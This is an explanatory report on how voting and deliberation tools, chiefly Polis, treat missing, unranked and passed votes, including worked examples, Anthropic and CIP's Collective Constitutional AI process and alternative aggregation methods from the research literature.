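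Suppose 13 residents choose between a park, a library, a gym and a museum. Six list only the park and three list only the library. The other four rank the gym first, then the library, the museum and the park. Each of the nine short ballots gives 3 points to the option it lists, leaving 2, 1 and 0 for the other three. The organisers could give each unranked option 0 points, 1 point (the average of the remaining scores) or 2 points (the highest).

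| Points for each unranked option | Park | Library | Gym | Museum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 18 | 17 | 12 | 4 | Park |
| Average of the remaining points | 21 | 23 | 21 | 13 | Library |
| Maximum of the remaining points | 24 | 29 | 30 | 22 | Gym |

The same ballots produce three different winners. If unranked options get zero, a resident who lists only the park puts it 3 points ahead of every rival. Nobody can do that with a complete ranking, so people have a reason to leave out their second choices. If unranked options get the maximum, the lead shrinks to 1 point. This encourages people to rank everything, but it weakens the ballots of those who know about only one option.

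The average has the best theoretical support, because it treats the unranked options as tied. Brandt, Dong and Peters define an option's Borda score through head-to-head contests. For each rival, they take the number of voters who prefer the option and subtract the number who prefer the rival, then add up the results. If a short ballot counts as preferring every ranked option to every unranked one, and adds nothing to contests between two unranked options, this score ranks the options in the same order as the average does. Organisers could also leave the gaps unfilled and work out which options would win under some, or all, ways of completing the ballots.

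All three ways of scoring can still misrepresent someone who leaves out options because she doesn't know them. Laraki and Varloot give the example of the 2004 Senate election in New South Wales, which had 78 candidates. Suppose a voter knows five of them, likes two and dislikes three. If she could rank just those five and the Borda count gave the rest the average of the remaining points, the candidate she liked least would get 73 points and each of the 73 she didn't know would get 36, so her ballot would help the candidates she wanted to keep out. In the actual election, voters had to rank all 78 candidates or adopt a party's ranking, and about 95% of Australians adopted one. The parties thus supplied most of the preferences that voters didn't have, and Laraki and Varloot complain that this made the outcome depend on strategic games between parties.

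The number of options can affect the result even when every voter ranks all of them. In an example from Eaves, three voters rank four options, and option *w* beats option *y* by 9 points to 8. If the organisers remove a third option, *x*, and the voters keep the others in the same order, *w* and *y* tie with 7 points each. On a platform where participants can add proposals, a new proposal could change which of the existing ones wins, even if nobody changes their mind about those.

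Grades let the voter in New South Wales express her views more fully, because she can give three candidates a bad grade and leave the ones she doesn't know blank. Paris adopted such a system in 2020 for its participatory budget, in which residents help decide how the city spends part of its money. Residents grade as many projects as they like, and the city compares projects by the share of each grade they received. In 2022, about 150,000 people voted, and every project received at least 1,000 grades, which Laraki and Varloot regard as enough to be statistically representative. However, a large number of grades doesn't ensure that the people who gave them are typical of Paris residents.

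## How does the deliberation platform Polis treat votes that were never cast?

Polis selects which statements each participant sees, unlike the Paris budget vote, where residents choose which projects to grade. Most missing votes on Polis are for statements that it never showed the participant.

Polis is an open-source website that dates from 2012. Governments, campaigners and companies use it to find out where large groups agree and disagree. The organiser, or convener, describes a topic and usually writes some opening statements. Participants vote on one statement at a time and can add their own, which Polis shows to others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software places participants on a map according to their votes, sorts them into opinion groups and looks for statements that every group supports. A vote that was never cast has a different effect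 at each of these steps.

The number of empty cells depends heavily on the convener. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.5 million votes. Where the list of statements was short enough to finish, the median participant voted on 93% of the statements available to them. In open-ended conversations, where the list kept growing, the figure was 15%. Yet the median participant spent just under four minutes voting in both kinds, and cast 33 votes in the first and 27 in the second. An almost empty table may therefore mean only that the list was long. (Gelauff compared existing conversations rather than running an experiment, so other differences between them may also play a part.)

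### From an empty cell to a place on the map

Suppose Maya joins a conversation with 100 statements and votes on 25 before she leaves. For each one she can press "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure", which Polis codes as 1, −1 and 0. Her cells for the other 75 statements stay empty. She saw at most one of those statements, the one on her screen when she left. On Agora, a related platform that lets people choose the order of the statements, an empty cell could also mean she saw a statement and avoided it.

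Before drawing the map, Polis removes anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on everything available. Small and colleagues explain that these people would otherwise clump together in the middle, but call the number "somewhat arbitrary". *Minimum Voting Threshold*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, calls it a "magic number" and notes that the threshold is sometimes stricter.

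Polis's seven-vote threshold excludes many participants from its opinion groups, so their votes don't count towards the consensus score, which Polis calculates group by group. In one conversation about biodiversity, 441 of 536 participants met the threshold. jucor (2026), a contributor to Polis's code, used that conversation as a test case in a code change titled *IGNORE -- crash from spr#2505*. In Gelauff's collection, at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten came back for another. Passes count towards the threshold, so someone who passes on seven statements affects the score, unlike someone who thinks hard about only six.

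Maya has voted often enough, so Polis fills each of her 75 empty cells with the average of the votes other people cast on that statement. In the running example, the average vote is (42 − 18)/60 = 0.4 on proposal A and (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6 on proposal B. Polis would fill in those two numbers for a participant who had seen neither proposal.

Polis then turns the table into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants' votes differ most. A person's position along each direction is a weighted sum:

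position = sum over all statements of *w* × (*v* − *m*)

Here *v* is her vote on a statement, *m* is the average vote on it, and *w* is the statement's weight, which is large if the statement helps tell people apart. In a cell that Polis has filled with the average, *v* equals *m*, so the cell adds nothing. This is sensible, because a statement Maya never saw can't push her towards either side. But it means that only 25 of the 100 statements can move her away from the centre.

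Suppose Leo holds the same views as Maya and votes on all 100 statements. If the 25 statements Maya saw are typical, she is placed a quarter as far from the centre as Leo. Someone looking at the map would take her for a moderate, although she differs from Leo only in having voted on fewer statements.

Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's position by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number the person voted on. Maya's factor is √(100/25) = 2, which moves her from a quarter of Leo's distance to half of it. In general, someone who has voted on a fraction *f* of the statements is placed at √*f* of the distance she would reach if she had voted on all of them, which is 26% for someone with seven votes out of 100.

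Multiplying by *C*/*C*ₚ without the square root would put Maya exactly where Leo is. Small and colleagues found in testing that this was too aggressive early on, because it assumes that a person's first few votes reliably predict her later ones. If she had cast seven votes out of 100, it would magnify any chance pattern in those votes about fourteen times.

The milder correction can also overshoot. Polis tends to show heavily weighted statements first, so Maya's 25 votes probably moved her further than 25 typical votes would have. This error and the one from the square root have opposite effects, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

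Small and colleagues also reported a bug that weakens the correction. The code counted statements that moderators had removed as if everybody had voted on them. If moderators had removed 300 other statements from Maya's conversation, she would be counted as having voted on 325 out of 400, and her factor would fall from 2 to 1.1. The developers planned to fix this in a later release.

Replacing missing votes with averages affects the map's axes as well as people's positions on it. Like any mean imputation, it multiplies a statement's variance by its response rate, so the statements that many people saw shape the map most, and a divisive statement submitted late has little effect.

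ejplatform's published code for EJ, a Brazilian platform inspired by Polis, lets the analyst fill missing votes with the statement's average, zero or any other number. Zero is the neutral default, but it can distort a map of opinions in a way that doesn't show up in a simple count. Suppose half the participants have seen a statement and all of them agreed with it, which is recorded as 1. Filling in the average gives everyone a 1, so the statement separates nobody. Filling in zeros gives half the participants a 1 and half a 0, so the map can separate people who saw the statement from people who didn't, as though they held different opinions. Since later arrivals see more of the new statements, some of the resulting "opinion groups" could be groups of early and late participants.

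### Sorting people into groups

Once everyone has a position on the map, Polis groups them with k-means clustering, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It tries between two and five groups and chooses the number that separates people best. Polis has no category for people who fit no group, so someone whose position depends on seven votes is assigned to a group just as Leo is, and her votes then count as part of that group's opinion.

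The number of groups also depends partly on how the conversation unfolded, because each update of the map starts from the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations. In 70 of them, the number matched what Polis had reported. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Neither count is necessarily right. Polis can never choose a single group, so a convener shouldn't take a result of two groups as evidence that the public is divided.

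### A score for agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by what its developers call group-informed or group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with the statement:

estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Polis then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. If 90% of one group agrees but only 20% of another does, the score is about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, however large the first group is. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this lets even a small group united against a statement keep it from scoring well.

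The formula leaves out votes that were never cast. The score is an available-case analysis done separately for each group, so it treats members who haven't voted on a statement as if they would agree with it as often as members who have. This assumption is more plausible on Polis than in an open survey because the software, not the participant, chooses the next statement. It's less plausible for people who leave early, since they can't vote on statements added after they leave.

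The extra 1 and 2 in the formula work like two imaginary votes, one for and one against. With no votes, the estimate for a group is one half. If everyone in the running example belonged to a single group, A would score 43/62 and B 17/22.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes cast | 70% | 80% |
| With Polis's two imaginary votes | 69% | 77% |
| With every missing answer counted as one half | 62% | 56% |

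Polis adds only two imaginary votes to a statement, however many people are silent, so its smoothing lowers B by less than 3 points and leaves it in the lead. The full neutral default lowers B by 24 points.

Smoothing matters more when a group has cast very few votes. If three members of a group have voted on a statement and all three agreed, the estimate is 4/5, the same as for a large group in which 20% disagreed. The effect also compounds across groups because the score multiplies their estimates. A statement on which nobody has voted starts at 1/4 with two groups and at 1/32 with five. Even without smoothing, a statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable. Researchers have since tested how reliable the score is when votes are missing, and have proposed alternatives.

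### What a pass counts as

A pass counts as a vote, so it increases the bottom of the fraction without increasing the top. A participant who passes because she is unsure therefore lowers a statement's estimate. Suppose ten of the 40 people who gave no answer on A had seen it and pressed "pass". A's estimate would drop from 69% to 43/72, or 60%, the same as if all ten had disagreed. If those ten had closed the page instead, the estimate would have stayed at 69%.

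Polis's developers have discussed whether this is right. One suggestion was to count a pass as half a disagreement, which would put A at 43/67, or 64%. One reply was that, of two statements with equal agreement, one might prefer the statement with more passes and fewer disagreements, but readers would lose track of which version of the score they were looking at. The alternatives offered in that reply were to leave such changes to analysts or to create a separate measure that penalises disagreement.

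Polis treats a pass differently on the map. It codes the pass as 0 and then subtracts the statement's average vote, so the effect of a pass depends on how popular the statement is.

| Response | Effect if the average vote is 0 | Effect if the average vote is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | +1 | +0.2 |
| Pass | 0 | −0.8 |
| Disagree | −1 | −1.8 |
| No vote | 0 | 0 |

If opinion on a statement is evenly divided, passing has the same effect as never having seen it. If nearly everyone agrees, a pass moves the person in the same direction as a disagreement, and almost half as far. Gelauff found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes had more agreement than disagreement, so the second case will be more common.

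The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* charts every vote in a conversation that a newspaper ran in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Agreement is blue, disagreement is red, and yellow stands for either a pass or "did not see". Readers therefore can't tell whether a mostly yellow column is a statement that puzzled people or one that hardly anyone saw, although the software stores passes and missing votes differently.

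### How early passes can hide a statement

Passes also affect which cells stay empty. When Maya finishes voting on a statement, Polis draws the next one at random, but gives some statements a higher chance than others. Gelauff reconstructs the rule from the source code:

priority = [(1 − *p*) × *a* × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *a* and *p* are the shares of agreements and passes, smoothed with the same extra 1 and 2 as before. *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and *S* is the number of votes it has received. The last factor favors new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

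A pass counts against a statement twice, because it raises *p* and lowers *a*, and the formula then squares the result. If *E* is the same, a statement with three agreements, one disagreement and one pass has about 11 times the priority of a statement with one agreement, one disagreement and three passes. A statement with five passes would have 1/36 of the priority it would have had with five disagreements, and 1/1,296 of the priority it would have had with five agreements.

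A few uncertain people at the start can thus keep most later participants from seeing a statement. The statement then gets few new votes, so its smoothed shares change slowly and it may stay hidden for a long time. However, its priority never reaches zero, and the order of statements matters much less in a conversation short enough for people to finish.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains the penalty on the grounds that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused. It adds that the developers are still debating whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. Gelauff's data offer some support for the project's explanation. Statements that moderators later rejected had drawn 6.7 percentage points more passes than other statements in the same conversation with as many votes, but not clearly more disagreement.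 Still, many people might pass on a statement such as "The chatbot should decline questions about medication" because the question is hard, and those who know most about it may arrive too late to see it.

The gaps this rule creates are what Rubin calls "missing at random", because they depend on votes that Polis has recorded and not on how the person would have voted. An analyst could in principle correct for them, but would need to know which statements Polis showed to each person and when. Gelauff found that these details are rarely included in the data that conveners can download.

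Polis gave every statement the same priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. While the bug was active, which votes were missing depended less on what earlier participants had thought. This is arguably better for measuring opinion, but worse for finding popular statements quickly.

### Agreement that authors never expressed

When someone submits a statement, Polis records her as agreeing with it without asking her, rather than treating her vote as missing. It does the same for the convener's opening statements.

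This is usually a reasonable guess, but a person might submit a statement to see how others react, or write down a view she has heard and doesn't share. Gelauff tried to estimate how often the guess is wrong by predicting each author's view from her earlier votes. For example, if people who agreed with statement X also tended to agree with the author's statement, an author who had agreed with X would probably agree with her own statement. Gelauff had enough information to do this for 6,980 of the 14,105 statements participants submitted. In 18.5% of those cases, the method predicted that the author would disagree with the statement Polis had recorded her as supporting.

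The true rate of disagreement is probably lower. Nobody asked the people who wrote the statements whether they agreed with them, and a forecast based on other votes will often be wrong about a statement that someone chose to write. As a check, Gelauff applied the same method to the next statement by someone else that each writer voted on. It predicted more support for writers' own statements than for these, so it has some predictive value, but the difference was modest.

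One automatic vote makes little difference to a statement with 80 other votes. It has more effect at the beginning, when it raises the smoothed share of agreement from one half to two-thirds and so helps the statement reach more people. Polis also records it as an ordinary "agree" vote, which goes further than filling in an average for the map. Grossi's objection to attributing attitudes to people who never expressed them applies here even though the statement's author is an active participant.

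### Rules for a chatbot from 1,000 Americans

In the best-known use of Polis in AI, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked Americans in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". A model compares pairs of possible responses against these principles, and the results guide the training. For this experiment, the public would supply the principles.

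The organisers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently both talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in trial runs without this filter had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues judged that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much weaker condition than the filter's. The vote matrix therefore excludes people who knew little about AI, even though chatbots' behaviour affects them too.

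The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements. A complete table would then have contained 1,002 × 275 = 275,550 votes. Even if every vote had gone to a statement that survived, people cast at most 14% of the possible votes. The organisers' own average of 34 votes per person gives 12%. (Dividing the total by 1,002 gives 38 votes each, probably because the total includes people whom the organisers later removed as invalid.)

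At least 86% of the table was therefore empty, about the same as in Gelauff's open-ended conversations. The organisers had changed Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. This requirement may explain why the average person cast just over 30 votes, and the table might have been emptier without it.

The empty cells affected the constitution mainly through the opinion groups. Polis's standard method found two groups, after filling about 240 of the average participant's 275 cells with other people's average votes. Someone who voted on 34 of the 275 statements would be placed about a third as far from the centre as if she had voted on all of them, even after the correction for sparse voters. If the bug that Small and colleagues described was still present, the correction would have done almost nothing, because moderators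 had removed three-quarters of the statements. Some people near the middle could easily have been put in the wrong group. Such errors matter less for a statement that nearly everyone liked than for one that divided people.

Within each group, the score ignored missing votes. Polis's two imaginary votes made little difference, because the average statement had up to 139 real ones. Even with 139 votes, a different random selection of voters could have moved the score by about 0.1 in either direction, if the two groups were equally large and 85% of the voters in each agreed. The cut-off for entering the constitution was 0.723, and the median statement scored 0.70, so many statements may have been close enough to the cut-off for chance to decide whether they got in.

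The organisers chose that cut-off to make the list of public statements about as long as Anthropic's existing constitution, so that the training would work as before. The constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They did not base the cut-off on a view about how much agreement is enough.

Passes could also decide a close case. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to reach the cut-off of roughly 0.723 (0.85 × 0.85). If more than about 15% of each group passed, it would miss the cut-off even if nobody disagreed. Suppose each group cast 70 votes on a statement, with 60 agreements, five disagreements and five passes. Its score would be (61/72)² = 0.718, just too low. Without the passes it would be (61/67)² = 0.83. Leaving out passes everywhere would have raised other statements' scores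 too, and so raised the cut-off. The statements that lost out were therefore those that drew more passes than their competitors, which could include technical or difficult ones.

Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, but they published the data so that others could. They treated passes as "neutrality or indecision" when measuring polarisation, and reduced a statement's score in proportion to its share of passes. This lowered the median score only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that passes made up roughly a tenth of the votes on a typical statement, or fewer. The other measure, however, counted passes as a lack of support, so a statement with 10% passes in each group could have only about 5% disagreement and still qualify.

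One of the organisers' 21 opening statements was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official medical, legal or other professional advice. Anthropic's constitution has principles to that effect, but the public constitution does not. The score alone can't show whether people wanted such advice from a chatbot or were unsure. Two other opening statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the two groups disagreed about them.

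Because Polis had not shown everyone the same statements, the organisers also had to decide what to do with repeated ideas. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the process, explains that some participants may have submitted an idea without having seen similar ones. Keeping every version would have accidentally given the idea extra weight, so the organisers merged them. They weren't sure this was right, since repetition can also be a sign that many people care about an idea. The final list, published in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution, and the two overlap by about half.

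Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. According to Huang and colleagues, the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested and did about equally well on language and mathematics. These results show that a model can learn from such a list, but not whether the list would have been the same if participants had voted on more of the statements.

### Later projects

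CIP has since turned the method into a tool that any group can use. CIP's *Community Models* describes how members propose and vote on principles through Polis, and how the same consensus score selects those with high support in every opinion group. The system has an existing model draft a reply, check it against the constitution and revise it, rather than training a new one. Journalists in Sri Lanka, online influencers in Nigeria and people returning to society after long prison sentences completed the process. The former prisoners wanted the model to put legal counsel ahead of contact with parole officers, a need that CIP thinks outside experts would probably have missed.

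Many participants hardly used the resulting chatbots, partly because anyone can already tell an ordinary chatbot how to behave. CIP concluded that collective rules are more useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as AI tutors across a school district or tools for sorting hospital patients. But the rules for such systems affect far more people than are likely to vote on them.

Missing votes also affect the score more in a small community than they did among 1,002 Americans. In a community with two groups of five people, a principle that all ten agree with scores (6/7)² = 0.73, barely above the 2023 cut-off. If two people in each group don't vote on it and the other three agree, the score falls to (4/5)² = 0.64.

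## Can opinions be aggregated without filling in the missing votes?

Polis fills the empty cells of its vote matrix with averages because its map needs a complete matrix, but many other calculations work without one. Organisers can work out which results hold whatever the missing votes would have been, ask for the votes that matter most, use only the votes people cast, or decline to announce a result.

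### Which options could still win?

*Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) suggests looking at every way of completing the ballots. An option is a *possible winner* if it wins in at least one completion and a *necessary winner* if it wins in all of them.

Lang's later survey, *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, gives an example with three voters. Suppose they are choosing between a park, a library and a gym. Voter 1 says only that the park is her first choice. Voter 2 says only that she prefers the library to the park. Voter 3 ranks the gym first, then the park, then the library. Voter 1 has two possible rankings and voter 2 has three, so there are six possible completions of the votes.

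| Voter 2's full ranking | Most first choices | Beats both rivals head to head |
|---|---|---|
| Gym, library, park | Gym | Gym |
| Library, gym, park | Three-way tie | Gym if voter 1 prefers it to the library, otherwise none |
| Library, park, gym | Three-way tie | Park |

If the option with the most first choices wins and ties count as wins, the gym is a necessary winner, and the library and the park are possible winners. If ties go to the library, only the gym or the library can win. If the winner has to beat both rivals head to head, the park and the gym are possible winners, but there is no necessary winner.

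One more answer can settle the winner under each rule. If voter 2 says that she prefers the park to the gym, her ranking must be library, park, gym. Whatever voter 1's second choice is, the park then beats both rivals head to head, and the library wins on first choices if it wins ties. The two rules still pick different winners, but missing votes don't cause that disagreement.

Konczak and Lang think this approach best suits voters who have a full ranking that the organisers don't yet know. It suits an undecided voter less well, because every completion gives her a ranking she doesn't have.

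The approach also works for proposals that arrive late. In another of Lang's examples, 12 people have voted, with five first choices for one option, four for the second and three for the third. Then someone adds a fourth option, and nobody knows who would switch to it. Ties go to the older options, in order of their original support. The second option can still win if two of the leader's supporters switch. The third option can't win, because it would need three of the leader's supporters and two of the runner-up's to switch, which would give the new option a winning five votes. If two new options split those five votes, the third option could win, so organisers can rule out fewer options as a platform accepts more proposals.

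Checking every completion is rarely practical, since even the 120 missing answers in the running example have 2¹²⁰ completions if each would be "agree" or "disagree". For simple approval counts, a shortcut is to compare each option's best and worst possible totals. Konczak and Lang believed that the same shortcut would find the possible winners under rules that score rankings, but other researchers later corrected this. For example, suppose a single voter prefers both the park and the library to the gym, but hasn't said which of the two she likes better. The gym's best possible total of first choices is zero, and the worst possible totals for the park and the library are also zero. Judging by those totals, the gym could tie for first place. But it can't, because either the park or the library must get her first choice. Lang reports that finding possible winners is often computationally hard.

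Organisers who want to choose several statements instead of one can ask which sets could still win. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, sort each voter's candidates into approved, disapproved and unknown, as in the vote matrix that Grossi describes. A hiring committee could then tell applicants who appear in no possible winning set that they won't get the job, and stop asking its members about them.

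But when many votes are missing, as in most vote matrices, hardly anything is certain. In the running example, the bounds on support for proposals A and B overlap, so both are possible winners and neither is a necessary one. Lang warns that when people rank only the options they know, almost every option is typically a possible winner.

Lang describes two ways to get a more decisive answer, but in this example both return to the neutral default. One is to count completions. A wins in about 84% of them, B wins in 12%, and the rest are ties, but weighting every completion equally is the same as deciding each missing vote by coin toss. The other is to choose the option whose worst-case error is smallest. Choosing A could be wrong by as many as 54 people, if B had 96 supporters and A had 42, while choosing B could be wrong by as many as 66. This method favours A, and with two proposals it always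 favours the one with the higher midpoint, as does counting each missing answer as one half.

### Choosing what to ask next

If a platform controls which statements people see, it can ask for the votes it needs. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to pick a few statements that represent a large group.

Suppose organisers want five statements to summarise the views of 100 people. If they take the five most popular, 51 people who agree with one another could fill all five places and leave the other 49 with none. Halpern and colleagues use a standard of fairness called *justified representation*. There is one place for every 20 people, so if any 20 people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the final list. A stronger version says that if 40 people have two approved statements in common,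 at least one of them must approve of two statements on the list, and so on for larger groups. Even the stronger version only guarantees this for one member of each group, but the method also ensures a minimum for the average number of listed statements that members approve of. For example, if 40 people share one approved statement, they must on average approve of at least one statement on the list.

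The algorithm scores a list of statements by giving each person 1 point for the first statement on it that she approves of, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. A statement therefore adds most to the score if it appeals to people who don't yet approve of anything on the list.

The algorithm starts with a list of any five statements. If there are 200 statements and each participant will vote on 20, it shows her the current five and 15 others. It needs her votes on the current five because the value of another statement to her depends on how many of those she approves of. Thirteen sets of 15 cover the other 195 statements, and the algorithm shows each set to a new random sample of participants. It then adds the statement that would raise the average score most, removes the one whose loss would lower it least, and repeats the process with new participants. The list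 meets the standard when no statement would add more than about a fifth of a point per person. The algorithm never guesses what someone thinks of a statement she hasn't seen.

A platform that fixes its questions in advance would need far more votes. Halpern and colleagues show why with a case in which organisers choose two statements and each participant votes on two. Half the participants approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve of statements 2 and 3. A fair list must include statement 1, because its supporters approve of nothing else. But all three statements have 50% support, so they look identical until someone votes on two of them together. If these three are hidden among 200 statements, 19,900 pairs might need checking, and the organisers don't know in advance which ones matter.

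With longer lists, a platform may need to look at votes on three or more statements together to see the difference. In the worst cases that Halpern and colleagues found, the number of people a platform must question grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of people by about 2,000. With the adaptive algorithm, the number of people would slightly more than double.

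The adaptive algorithm's guarantee still requires more than four billion participants for 200 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, according to the formula that Halpern and colleagues give. In practice the method needs far fewer. The researchers tested it on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, each casting 20 votes. A refined version, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising statements more often, passed a strict test of fairness in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements passed in 62%, even with access to every vote. The researchers first had to predict the votes missing from the Polis data, so the results depend partly on imputation, although a live platform wouldn't need it.

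On a live platform, statements that arrive late may not get enough votes for the guarantee to cover them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. They also assume that people either approve or disapprove of each statement they see, so their model doesn't account for passes.

Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, use a similar approach for a simpler goal. They want as many people as possible to approve of at least one statement on the list. With 1,000 statements and a list of eight, their algorithm needs 432,920 individual votes to be 95% sure of finding a list that covers at least 54% as many people as the best possible list. With 433 or more participants, this is fewer votes than if everyone voted on every statement.

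They tested their algorithms on 18 Polis datasets. On average, participants had seen 18.2% of the statements. Of their responses, 56.3% were approvals, 27.3% were disapprovals and 16.4% were neutral. The algorithms need a yes or no from every participant on every statement, so the researchers recorded neutral responses and missing votes as disapprovals. By those averages, participants had actually approved or disapproved of only about 15% of the statements.

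Lindeboom and colleagues had two reasons for this choice. First, they doubted that people's recorded votes were representative of how they would have voted on the other statements, partly because Polis doesn't select statements evenly and up to a third of participants often respond to only one. Second, most of the recorded votes were approvals, so predicting the rest from them would have made high coverage trivial to achieve. Recording every unknown vote as a disapproval gives the lowest coverage a list could have, because one more approval can never reduce the number of people covered.

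Recording unknown votes as disapprovals gives a sound lower limit, much like a survey researcher's lower bound, but it would describe participants' views poorly. The limit also applies only to some participants, because the researchers had already removed everyone who approved of nothing. When each person answered about one set of 20 questions, the algorithms reached roughly 85% to 95% of the coverage they achieved with the completed table. Lindeboom and colleagues point out that recording unknowns as disapprovals doesn't necessarily make this comparison harder for their algorithms.

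### Using pairs of votes

Organisers who can't choose the questions can still avoid filling in missing votes by using only the votes people cast. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) propose two alternatives to Polis's consensus score. Both reward statements supported by people who otherwise disagree, without needing a map or a fixed set of opinion groups.

The method scores a statement *x* by taking another statement *y* and dividing people into those who approve of *y* and those who disapprove. It then calculates the share of each group that approves of *x*, repeats this for every other statement, and averages the results. In the paper's example, six people vote on two statements. One of the two people who approve of *y* also approves of *x* (50%), and three of the four who disapprove of *y* approve of *x* (75%).

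One of the scores, in the version they mostly tested, takes the lower of the two rates, here 50%. The other, *pairwise disagreement*, is

4 × *w* × (1 − *w*) × *a*₁ × *a*₂

where *w* is the share of people who approve of *y*, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two rates of support for *x*. In the example it is 4 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/3. Averaged over all statements, this amounts to taking every pair of people who approve of *x* and adding up how often they disagree about other things.

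The two scores can rank statements differently. Suppose 100 people are split into camps of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 approve of a statement. The lower-rate score is highest if 60% of each camp approves (42 people and 18). Pairwise disagreement is highest if 30 people from each camp approve, because that creates the most pairs of supporters from opposite camps. Polis's score is also highest with that split.

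Anyone who hasn't voted on a statement is left out of comparisons that involve it. If one of the three people who approve of *x* but not *y* had never voted on *y*, the second rate would be two out of three instead of three out of four. Her vote on *x* would still count in comparisons with other statements she had voted on.

The drawback is that each comparison uses few people's votes. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, 339 people each voted on an average of 15.7% of the 54 statements. If those votes were spread evenly, only about eight people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. Averaging over dozens of other statements partly makes up for the small samples.

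Blair and colleagues tested the scores on approval ballots from studies of two French presidential elections, with 2,597 voters and 16 candidates in 2002 and 2,836 voters and 12 candidates in 2007. No votes are missing, so the researchers could compare the scores on complete data before deleting any votes. In 2007, the centrist François Bayrou, who had 47% approval, ranked first on both new scores. He ranked 11th out of 12 on Polis's score because of how its single set of groups happened to divide the voters. In 2002, the same candidate won on Polis's score and the lower-rate score, while the winner on pairwise disagreement had more supporters, who were less varied.

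The researchers then deleted votes and checked how far each score's ranking moved from its ranking with complete data. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is unchanged, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. They ran each test 20 times at observation rates (the share of votes kept) from 5% to 95%.

With votes deleted at random, both new scores kept rankings close to the originals, while Polis's score became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained. The new scores also remained stable in a simulation of Polis's own method of choosing statements, which shows people popular and divisive ones more often. In that simulation, the correlation for Polis's score was negative at low observation rates in both elections, meaning that its ranking was closer to the reverse of its original ranking than to the original. The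 median observation rate in a public collection of Polis datasets is 15.5%, which is within the range where Polis's score did badly.

Blair and colleagues think the likely cause is that Polis's score depends heavily on one grouping of voters, which becomes unreliable when votes are sparse. Other evidence supports this. They recalculated the scores from a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. When they used Polis's groups, their scores matched the official ones exactly. When they grouped the voters themselves, using a method as close to Polis's as they could make it, at least one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the votes were the same.

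But the French data may exaggerate the problem because there were so few candidates. The researchers left out anyone with fewer than seven votes, as Polis does. At an observation rate of 15.5%, a voter in the 2002 data keeps two or three votes on average, and if votes were deleted at random, fewer than one voter in 100 would keep at least seven. In a Polis conversation with 100 statements, the same rate would leave about 15 votes per person.

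Polis's two imaginary votes could also help to explain the negative correlation. If nobody in a group has seen a candidate, these votes set the candidate's score for that group to one half. Even the leading French candidates had less than 50% approval, so a popular candidate many voters saw could score lower than an unpopular one hardly anyone saw. This should happen less on Polis, where most statements have more agreement than disagreement. The negative correlation is therefore good evidence that the score can fail badly, but not that it usually does in real conversations. In three smaller datasets, with 60 to 82 voters, Polis's score performed closer to the new scores but still did worse overall.

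Blair and colleagues compared each score only with its own result on complete data, so their experiment can't show whether a stable ranking is correct or which score best captures common ground. In the Seattle conversation, each of the three scores ranked a different statement first. Those statements had approval rates of 59%, 63% and 72%, and there are no complete votes to check them against.

The new scores have a more basic limitation. Blair and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true scores as more people participate, and that the number of participants needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements. But the proof assumes that the chance that someone votes on a statement depends on the statement and not on the voter, whereas on Polis some people leave after a handful of votes and others vote on hundreds of statements.

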